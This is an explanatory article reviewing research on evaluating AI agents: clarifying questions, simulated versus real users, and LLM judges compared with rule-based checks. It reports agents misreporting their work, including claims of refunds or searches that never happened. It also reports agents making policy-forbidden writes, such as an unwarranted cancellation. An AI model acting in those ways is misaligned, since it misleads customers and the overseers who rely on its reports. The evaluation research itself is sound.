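| A specific question about anything else | Has no preference on that point |
| A general question, such as whether the user has any preferences for the car | Calls the question too vague |
| Ordinary conversation | Gives a neutral answer |

If the agent goes three turns without asking a question of the first type, the simulated user volunteers a preference at random. UserBench counts volunteered preferences separately from those the agent obtained by asking.

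### One trip, step by step

In one published run, Claude Sonnet 4 plans a trip from Los Angeles to New York with a flight, a rental car and a restaurant. The user has four preferences for each, or twelve in all. The agent searches for all three aspects and then asks about the flight:

| Agent's question | Reply | Preferences obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions at once, about connections, airlines, amenities and bags | The user doesn't mind a connecting flight | 1 |
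| The last three questions again | Too vague | 0 |
| Will you check a suitcase? | No preference | 0 |
| Which airlines do you prefer or avoid? | The user feels well looked after by United | 1 |
| Would you pay more for a shorter journey? | The user gets restless during long layovers | 1 |

The agent then submits flight F15, which is the best option and earns 1 point. A suitable but more expensive flight would have earned 0.8, and any other flight 0. The score for the trip is the average across its aspects. If the agent went on to choose a suitable but more expensive car and an unsuitable restaurant, its score would be:

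(1 + 0.8 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.6

UserBench also reports how well the agent asked about preferences. Three of the agent's five messages drew out a preference, so 60% were valid. The agent obtained three of the twelve preferences, or 25%. Neither figure affects the main score. The agent found the best flight after drawing out only three of the four flight preferences.

The simulated user was inconsistent. It answered the first bundle of four questions but rejected the second, shorter one as too vague. The second bundle asked about airlines, and a real customer who liked United would probably have said so then.

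### What the first scores measured

Qian and colleagues tested eleven models in two ways. In the main test, the agent could submit one option per aspect. In the other, it could submit several, and only the best one counted. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Score, one option | Choices that met every preference | Preferences obtained by asking | Score, several options | Preferences obtained by asking, several options |
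|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 36.1% | 24.1% | 0.71 | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 32.8% | 23.9% | 0.67 | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 31.8% | 26.3% | 0.61 | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.21 | 21.8% | 18.9% | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 17.1% | 8.1% | 0.23 | 7.8% |

Qian and colleagues write that models matched all of the user's intent only about 20% of the time. The closest figure in their results is 22%, the average across the eleven models, but it counts each aspect of a trip separately, so a suitable hotel counts even if the flight is wrong. The rate for whole trips would be lower. If GPT-4o had an independent 36.1% chance of getting each of three aspects right, it would get the whole trip right about 5% of the time.

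An agent that discarded the five useless options and picked at random from the other 13 would meet every preference 23% of the time (3/13), about as often as the average model. The models also had to search correctly and finish within 20 turns, so some of their failures may be unrelated to how well they understood the user.

GPT-4o's score more than doubled when it was allowed several options, although it obtained far fewer preferences by asking. The extra points came from more guesses. A benchmark that scores intent by outcome therefore needs to limit guesses or separately measure what the agent learned.

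The models in this test are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are outdated, but later papers still use the design. *UserRL* (2025) uses UserBench's scoring in one of eight environments for training agents, and *EAU* (2026) tests agents on the same set of environments.

### Agents that ask and agents that guess

UserBench doesn't test the same trip with every preference stated at the start, so it cannot measure how much the missing information lowers agents' performance. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for programming. It uses 500 real reports of software problems and a vaguer summary of each, written by GPT-4o. Agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the full report. In the third condition, the instructions required agents to ask questions.

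Asking the user questions improved results by up to 74% over guessing. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, which a real person reporting a fault might not know.

Agents often didn't ask questions when asking was optional. Claude Sonnet 4, told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, asked no questions on 44% of the vague summaries and asked unnecessarily on 8% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when it was told that questions were critical to success.

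Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 300 programming and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Each task has three to five gaps or contradictions that only the user can resolve. For instance, an agent has to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database, but nothing in the task defines "quick". Agents usually discover these problems only after they start work. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded.

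| Model | Database, full information | Database, agent may ask | Programming, full information | Programming, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These agents could do the work but rarely obtained all the information they needed. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 22.7% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2%. However, Trinh and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking questions, and an agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. Ordinary requests, by contrast, often leave out details that an agent can safely infer.

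Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) included such cases in *LHAW*. They removed information from existing tasks and ran agents on the altered versions to see how much the omission mattered. They classed the missing information as critical if every run failed and as harmless if the agents still reliably succeeded. On a mix of 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on all 100 with full instructions, on 47 with information missing, and on 78 when it could ask questions. These figures also count a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded.

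### Missing goals and missing rules

Agents may be least likely to ask when the missing information is a rule. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 48 tasks, each with a full version and six vaguer ones. To succeed, a run had to finish the intended task and obey all its rules, including any that the vaguer version left out.

| Version of the task | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success if the user had answered |
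|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 76.5% | Not applicable |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Rule missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal tends to stop the work, which gives the agent a reason to ask. Agents can keep working when a rule is missing, so they finished as often as before and broke the rule every time. The 0% score is harsh because nobody had told the agents about the rule, but a user who forgot to mention that some records were private would still want the agent to check before opening them.

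No user answered questions in this experiment. When an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the agent's average result on the full version of the task. The last column therefore makes the generous assumption that any question gets the agent all the missing information.

The software that connects a model to its tools also affected how often agents asked questions. In runs with unclear instructions, agents asked 8.5% to 10.7% of the time with three of the four programs tested, and 26.6% of the time with the fourth. A developer who measures how often a model asks in one program therefore cannot assume the rate will be the same in another.

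### Counting the user's effort

A score that rewards questions can encourage an agent to ask too many. When UserBench is used as a training environment, its default settings give an agent 0.2 points for each question that draws out a preference and take nothing away for useless ones, so an agent could ask about everything it can think of within the 20-turn limit. Qian and colleagues rarely saw this in their tests, and suggest reducing the reward for answers that come late.

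Newer agents sometimes ask too many questions. In Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rose by 32 points when the agents could ask questions. But GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs, compared with 73% for Sonnet, and asked more each time. Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07, so GPT-5.2's users would have answered more than twice as many questions for the same benefit.

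HiL-Bench combines both kinds of error in one score, Ask-F1, which applies the F1 formula to the agent's questions. Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves.

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. A simple average of precision and recall would be 44%, which is too high for an agent that asked 46 irrelevant questions.

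An agent can still repeat good questions without lowering its Ask-F1 precision, because these definitions count a second question about a gap it has already resolved as relevant. The metric also weights all questions equally, although choosing between two airlines takes less effort than explaining a company's accounting rules.

An agent wastes a question when it could find the answer itself or when the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but both got nearly the same amount of information. Sonnet first explored the code and then asked about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting the problem was unlikely to know.

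How many questions an agent should ask depends on the value of the user's time. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive. It asked the waiting user 266 questions across 300 runs, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. It asked the executive 124, and its score rose by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions added about 9 points. They could be worth asking before an agent buys a non-refundable ticket but not when it is drafting an email. The study doesn't measure how much an interruption burdens the user.

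### Simulated users compared with real people

All the scores above that involve a user's answers were measured with simulated users. Two studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people and kept the agent and the end-state check the same.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 retail tasks. They chose the tasks so that the agent's success rates with a simulated user were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. At a given level of difficulty, the results with people and with the simulated user differed by 15.1 points on average.

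| Tasks | Success with simulated user | Success with American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate level | 60% | 39.0% |

Chance may explain part of the first gap. The researchers picked the hardest tasks because the agent had failed them in all five runs, and some of those failures would have been bad luck. The same reasoning does not explain the second gap. The agent averaged about 68% across all the retail tasks, so rerunning tasks on which it had scored 60% should have produced a slightly higher score rather than a much lower one.

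A company that tested its agent only with a simulated user would also not learn that the agent served some groups of customers worse than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results with the simulated user differed by an average of 11.7 points from those with the first group and 20.3 points from those with the second.

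Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger study, with 451 people, 165 tasks and 31 models playing the user. The models were more cooperative than people, gave more information at the start and were less likely to object when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best model scored 76.0, and GPT-4o, which plays the user in UserBench, scored 71.2. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

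Participants in both studies were acting out written instructions, not spending their own money. If a participant forgot to mention a required preference, the agent could fail τ-bench's check, so some of the difference may come from people departing from the script. Real customers forget things too, but no script determines which result is correct for them.

These findings don't mean that UserBench's scores are too high, because its simulated user follows stricter rules than τ-bench's. It rejects broad questions, reveals one preference at a time and speaks in hints, which may make it harder to deal with than a person. It is also easier in some ways, since it never loses patience, changes its mind or leaves before the 20th turn. Qian and colleagues report no comparison with real users, so it is unclear which effect is larger. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained 26.3% of the simulated user's preferences,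 and it might have obtained more or less from real travellers.

HiL-Bench goes further in the same direction. Its simulated user gives a prepared answer if a question matches one of the gaps, and otherwise replies only "irrelevant question". This makes the results easier to reproduce, but the agent cannot learn from the partial answers or corrections a real person might give.

The model that plays the user can also change the result. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated user, the success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Scores for how an agent interacts may be even more sensitive. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), one agent's proactivity score ranged from 74.9 to 89.5 across five simulated users, while its productivity score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1.

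Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several user models. This would show whether a score depends on one particular model, but would not reveal a fault they all share, such as being too cooperative. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the four existing sets of automatic tests for simulated users detected it. A team that relies on simulated users should therefore also run a sample of its tasks with real people and compare the results at each level of difficulty, since averages can hide large errors.

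## One set of runs, four evaluators: where the verdicts part

A simulated user affects how a run unfolds, and the evaluator affects its score. To isolate the evaluator's effect, researchers give several evaluators the same runs and compare their verdicts with people's. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgentRewardBench* for web-browsing agents, on tasks such as shopping or posting on a forum. They collected 1,302 traces from agents built on four models, and six experts judged whether the agent had achieved its goal in each trace. When two experts labelled the same traces, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

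### Lenient judges and strict rules

Lù and colleagues compared the experts' labels with verdicts from 12 LLM judges and from the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. In the table, a pass is the positive verdict for precision and recall.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |
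| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The GPT-4o judge had the highest precision of the 12 judges, yet about 30 of every 100 runs it passed had actually failed. The rules, by contrast, rejected 44 of every 100 successful runs. In one of those runs, a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, but the rule accepted only the name by itself.

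The judges often accepted what the agent wrote. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket, reported that it had found it, and stopped. The judge passed the run and described the cereal as purchased. In another run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim.

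These errors can change which agent looks better. The next table gives success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in the study.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge's scores were too high for every agent, and the rule-based scores were too low. Both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts scored Qwen2.5-VL nine points below GPT-4o. Averaging the two automatic scores would still put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, at 41% to 38%.

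The judges also had to report whether the agent had caused unwanted side effects, such as buying extra products. A judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged 71% of the runs in which the experts saw a side effect, but only about one in 14 of the runs it flagged had one. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer judges may do better.

### A forbidden cancellation, scored four ways

The web tasks came with no company policy, so they could not show whether a judge notices an agent doing something forbidden. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this on τ²-bench, where customer-service agents have to follow written rules. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini attempted 90 airline and retail tasks, 24 times each, for a total of 2,160 runs. Four evaluators scored every run:

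- The end-state check is τ²-bench's own scoring. It compares the final database and the required actions with a reference.
- The judge is GPT-4.1-mini. It reads the customer's situation, the conversation and the tool calls, then returns pass or fail.
- The judge with the policy is the same model with the same prompt, plus the full policy document.
- The write check is code that compares two facts: whether the reference includes a write, meaning a change to the database, and whether the agent made one. Im calls it the boundary evaluator.

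The write check has four possible results:

| | Agent made a write | Agent made no write |
|---|---|---|
| Reference includes a write | Pass | Fail (missed action) |
| Reference includes no write | Fail (forbidden write) | Pass (correct refusal) |

In Im's main example, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The policy allows cancellations only under certain conditions, and nothing in the conversation shows that they are met, so the agent should refuse. Instead, it calls `cancel_reservation`, the tool cancels the reservation, and the conversation ends politely.

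| Evaluator | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| End-state check | Fail | The reservation should still exist |
| Judge | Pass | The customer asked for a cancellation and got one |
| Judge with the policy | Probably pass | It passed all 11 forbidden writes that people later confirmed |
| Write check | Fail, forbidden write | The agent made a write and the reference has none |

The judge's mistake is understandable because the request, the tool call, the result and the reply all agree with each other, and the fault appears only when someone compares them with the policy. The judge that had the policy seldom used it.

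Such cases were common in the airline domain. With the benchmark's ordinary agent, the write check found 58 forbidden writes in 300 airline runs and 2 in 240 retail runs. The airline policy requires agents to refuse under many conditions, and the tasks put agents under pressure to act anyway.

### Why a stable judge can be wrong

Im had the judge score every run twice. The two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but the judge's final verdict matched the end-state check only 56.2% of the time. The counts show that these disagreements were one-sided.

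| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check passed | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| End-state check failed | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |

The judge passed 2,065 of the 2,160 runs, or 96%. That high pass rate alone explains most of its stability, since two evaluators that each passed 95% of runs at random would agree about 90% of the time. An evaluator that passed every run without reading it would always agree with itself, and would agree with the end-state check 53.4% of the time, less than three points below the judge's rate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.07 between the judge and the end-state check.

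If a judge always counts a polite ending as proof of success, it will make the same mistake when run a second time, and the matching verdicts will look like confirmation.

### Comparing the evaluators with people

The end-state check can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the reference. They answered three questions about each run:

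- Did the agent handle the task correctly, which could mean refusing the request?
- Did it comply with the policy?
- Was it right to make, or not make, a write?

The sample included different patterns of disagreement between the evaluators, and Im weighted the results to estimate rates for all 2,160 runs. The last two columns concern the first question and give each type of error as a share of all runs.

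| Evaluator | Agreement on task | Agreement on policy | Agreement on write decision | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Write check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

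By these estimates, the agents handled 57% of the tasks correctly, but the judge passed 95%. A company that relied on this judge would greatly underestimate how often its agent failed. The judge was less than two points better than a rule that always answers "yes".

None of the four evaluators beat that rule on policy compliance. The two human annotators also found the question hard. They first agreed on 65% of the runs, then clarified their criteria and labelled the policy question again. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was only 0.31, because both now answered "yes" most of the time. It is therefore unclear which evaluator judges compliance best. The task results are more reliable, because the annotators' agreement was 84.2%, with a kappa of 0.69.

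### Stronger judges and the 11 forbidden writes

The annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes among the 120 runs. In the main experiment the judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. But Im had shortened long tool results and conversations before giving them to the judge, which might have removed the evidence. So Im repeated the test with complete transcripts and added two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. The third column counts runs that the annotators approved on all three questions.

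| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 | Agreement on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Write check | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| End-state check | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

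Giving the small judge complete transcripts made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the others but still passed more than half of the forbidden writes. When given the policy, it caught all 11, but it also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures. It failed at least 91 of all 120 runs, which largely explains why it caught every forbidden write.

Some of those 40 rejections may be more reasonable than they look. When the annotators clarified their criteria, they decided that a run complied with the policy if its final state did, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. A strict judge applying the same policy could fail a run for such a mistake. Procedure-Aware Evaluation would count some of these runs as corrupt successes.

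The write check's perfect score follows from how Im defined a confirmed forbidden write. Im counted a run as one if the annotators rejected the write decision and the agent had made a write that the reference did not include. The write check tests for the second condition, so it could not have missed any of the 11. The end-state check had a similar advantage, because an unexpected write normally leaves the database different from the reference.

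A fairer test uses the 53 runs in which the annotators found the write decision wrong for any reason. The write check caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the end-state check caught 40. In most of the runs the write check missed, the agent was supposed to make a write and did, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, an agent that exchanged a keyboard for the wrong model would pass this check.

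Even so, the write check, a rule that compares two facts and needs no model, scored about three points higher in overall agreement on the task than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the study. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 14 points in the write check's favour to 8 points in the judge's.

Unlike a judge, that rule requires someone to specify in advance whether each task calls for a write. Im suggests that a company could do this for each type of request, which is much easier than writing out the correct final database. But whether a cancellation is allowed often depends on the fare, the booking date and the insurance, so a single label for "cancel my flight" would not be enough. The company would need code that looks up those facts, much as ToolGuard does.

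The study also includes only 11 forbidden writes, the cases that matter most, so GPT-5.6 Sol's six passes are compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%. One annotator was Im, who designed the study, and the other worked for the same organisation. They had to resolve disagreements on 62 of the 120 runs, although the main results held when Im used only the labels they had agreed on independently. The agents' models date from April 2025 and all the judges came from OpenAI, so other combinations of agent and judge could produce different rates.

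### Why another judge looked more accurate

The judge in Procedure-Aware Evaluation also read τ-bench's policies, and reviewers confirmed about nine in ten of the violations they checked. But when GPT-5.6 Sol judged runs with the policy, Im's annotators found a fault in only 56% to 61% of the runs it failed. The figure is a range because the verdicts on 12 runs can't be determined from Im's totals.

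The two judges received different information. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gave its judge the policy, the full transcript and reference information about the task. In the cancellation example, such a reference would show that a correct agent cancels nothing, so the judge would only have to detect the extra call. This judge also answered a separate question for each kind of violation and identified the turn where it occurred, whereas Im's judge gave a single verdict on the whole run.

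The human checks also differed. In Procedure-Aware Evaluation, reviewers assessed problems the judge had already flagged, which may have made them more inclined to agree, whereas Im's annotators did not know any evaluator's verdict. The precision figures from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, and neither study isolates the effect of the reference.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) isolates the effect of giving judges a reference when they score tool calls. Six judges scored the same calls with and without the reference, in 321,648 paired evaluations, and the benchmark compared their scores with those of a program. According to Im, as the tasks got harder, the judges' agreement with the program fell 1.5 times faster when they had no reference. A live service usually has no reference for each conversation, so a judge that performs well on a benchmark with references may do worse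 in production.

### Paired discrimination

Human labels are expensive, and people disagree about some of them. Mohammadi's support desk needs none, because each faulty run is a correct run with a known fault inserted. As a formula, the paired discrimination he measures there is:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags both kinds of run equally often scores 0.

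Take the 17 clean runs in which a customer was due a full refund. A judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged 13 of them, although nothing was wrong. Suppose that someone now removes the eligibility check from each run and leaves the reply unchanged. The judge receives the same text as before, so it should flag the same 13:

13/17 − 13/17 = 0

The judge tended to flag refund replies whether or not the agent had skipped the check. Someone who looked only at the faulty runs would miss this and report that the judge caught 76% of the skipped checks. A second judge that flagged all 17 faulty runs and none of the 17 clean ones would score 17/17 − 0/17, or 1.

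Detection rates can overstate how well a judge finds serious faults, even when it does detect some, because the judge may also flag clean runs. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that didn't. Subtracting the rates at which it flagged the clean originals left scores of only 0.39 and 0.05. All of the 0.39 came from one type of fault, in which the agent stopped early and told the customer it was still looking into the request. The judge flagged all 50 of those runs and 17 of their 50 originals, so its score for that type was 0.66.

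Mohammadi later gave the judge model the same prompts on a newer version of the software that runs it. Detection rates for the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, but paired discrimination was zero both times. A team that tracked only detection rates would have thought the judge had become much worse, when it had never been able to distinguish runs with these faults from runs without them.

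### Seeing the steps and checking them

The step-checking judge caught all of these hidden faults, but it differed from the reply-only judge in both the material it saw and the instructions it followed, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations of material and instructions. The table shows paired discrimination for the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| What the judge saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
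|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge had to see the agent's steps before any instruction could help, and even then the instruction affected whether it caught the less obvious faults. When the judge could see every step but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged all 100 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy.

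Asking the step-checking judge three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the cost without a measurable improvement. The judge missed 42 of the 50 promises that Mohammadi had added to replies, such as a courier collection nobody had arranged. All three attempts missed the promise in 32 of those 42 cases, so voting could not correct the error.

Mohammadi's clean separation of good and bad runs partly reflects how simple the runs were. Each had about six steps, and the judge's prompt contained an eight-point procedure that covered every inserted fault. In 60 runs of a real model on the same support desk, code found faults in 13, in each of which the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that made the issue sound resolved. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13. But it also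 flagged 18 of the 47 runs in which the code found no fault, while the step-checking judge flagged 4 of them.

### Confident endings

Replies that sound like a resolution also mislead judges on τ²-bench. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 runs by eight model families and found that 1,730 runs failed the end-state check. In 616 of these failures (36%), the agent claimed to have completed the task. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund was on its way when the database had no record of one. Agents made such claims in almost half of the airline and retail failures but in only 3% of failures in telecom, where the simulated user can check the phone. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, though evidence from a single domain cannot establish that.

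Advani tested how well five judges could tell these false claims from real successes. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen success, where chance is 0.5. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was not shown the agent's final message. It scored 0.576 when it was shown the message.

Telling the judges to check each step helped little, with scores between 0.458 and 0.590. Adding the task's full specification also helped little, raising Sonnet's score only to 0.632. So the step-checking that worked in Mohammadi's short runs did not carry over to these longer conversations. Reference information is not always enough either, at least for these judges, which are older than GPT-5.6 Sol.

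The judges also consistently rated runs in which an agent admitted that it could not finish as more likely to have failed than runs in which it falsely claimed success. A developer who used such a judge to choose between agents could therefore pick the one that misreported its results.

A simple program that learned which words and phrases accompany false claims reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani reports that it found 72% of the false claims by flagging 10% of runs, while the best judge found 13%. Those two percentages are not comparable. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the program's test were false claims, compared with about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of the false claims in that second test by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of false claims, so the program's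 advantage is probably real but smaller than the percentages suggest.

Half of the runs the program flagged at that level were false alarms. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.69. The program learns how false claims tend to sound but doesn't check whether the refund exists, so a company that can query its own database is better off doing that.

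### Judges that err the other way

Not every judge is too lenient. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 traces of agents operating Android phones. Human annotators had labelled each trace a success or a failure. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and a simple method that showed the model up to 48 screenshots was often the best.

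Wang and colleagues then examined traces that at least four of five existing methods had misjudged, using two of the models.

| Judge model | Traces most methods misjudged | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78 | 71 | 7 |

GPT-5-mini often relied on the last screenshot and missed evidence that the agent had finished the task earlier. Qwen2.5-VL-72B tended to accept partly completed tasks or overlook a condition, such as the car park having to be the nearest one. Both models used the same methods, so whether they wrongly rejected or wrongly accepted runs depended largely on the model. The prompt can also change which error an evaluator makes, as when GPT-5.6 Sol went from missing forbidden writes to rejecting correct runs after its prompt changed.

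A team can also adjust the balance between precision and recall by changing the voting rule. With GPT-5-mini, passing a run when at least three of the six methods approved it gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. The stricter rule would suit a team selecting good runs to train an agent on, because the agent can learn mistakes from runs that are wrongly passed. It would be a poor way to estimate how often the agent succeeds, since it rejects about a third of the successful runs.

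## A food-ordering agent in use: defects its judge noticed but did not report

Companies that run agents for customers usually have no references to evaluate them against. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined how well automatic evaluation works without references. The agent they studied takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia and is a product of their own company, Lumivate.

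The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions about products and places an order once the customer confirms it. The study covers one client, a coffee brand in Singapore whose customers write in English and Mandarin. Although the agent was in use, the study's conversations came from a program rather than real customers. The program generated them from scenarios such as a large group order or a cancellation, and each conversation had five to nine customer messages. People then read the transcripts and tool calls to find the defects.

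### Two separate verdicts

An LLM judge gives each conversation a pass or fail on three qualities: intent, brand voice (whether the agent sounds as the brand wants) and personalization. It can also write a note about a suspected bug. Failing scores go into a ledger, which the system uses to build regression tests.

A separate gate produces the overall verdict, which can block a release. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't reply or breaks a rule written in code. The gate doesn't use the judge's scores or notes, so a conversation could fail on all three qualities and still pass.

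### What people found in each batch

| Conversations | What reviewers counted | Confirmed by people | Caught automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166–196 | Recurring problems | 9 | 2 |
| 166–265 | Separate defects | 23 | 0 |
| 1–160, after fixes | Issues that survived a second review | 85 | No rate given |

These rows have different units, so they can't be averaged. A recurring problem is a fault that reviewers saw repeatedly, and it may cover many separate defects. The gate also failed none of the 100 conversations in the second batch, but Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of them contained a defect, so we can't calculate a detection rate.

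The first two batches appear to overlap. If the numbering is consistent, conversations 166–196 are also the first 31 of the second batch. The gate failed none of those, so it cannot have caught two problems among them. Both catches probably came from the ledger, although Zhang and colleagues credit the gate. If so, the 22% measures the judge and its ledger, while the 0% measures only the gate.

The samples are small. Two catches out of nine are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 6% to 55%, and none out of 23 with a rate of up to 14%. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, but mistakes by that analyst would not change the zero, because the gate passed everything it checked.

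The results may also not carry over to real customers. The generator favoured scenarios with complicated diets, cancellations and scheduling conflicts, which produce the kinds of defect that are hardest for automatic checks to catch. Zhang and colleagues expect the gate to catch relatively more defects in ordinary traffic, and do not claim that their percentages apply to other products.

### Where the judge's notes went

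Zhang and colleagues examined the judge's raw output for 220 conversations to find out why the gate caught so little. The judge had written a bug note on 125 of them. A program sorted the notes by keyword.

| What the note describes | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Failed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the order, or another safeguard | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
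| Product knowledge or tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 114 notes about confirmation or the cart, the judge filed 113 under brand voice. The rubric had no category for an order placed without the customer's agreement, and brand voice was the loosest of its three categories. Across all the batches, people identified 30 recurring problems. Half concerned keeping track of the order, safeguards such as confirmation, recovery after the conversation went off course, or safety, none of which had a category in the rubric. A developer who saw only a list of brand-voice failures might change the agent's tone without fixing the confirmation step.

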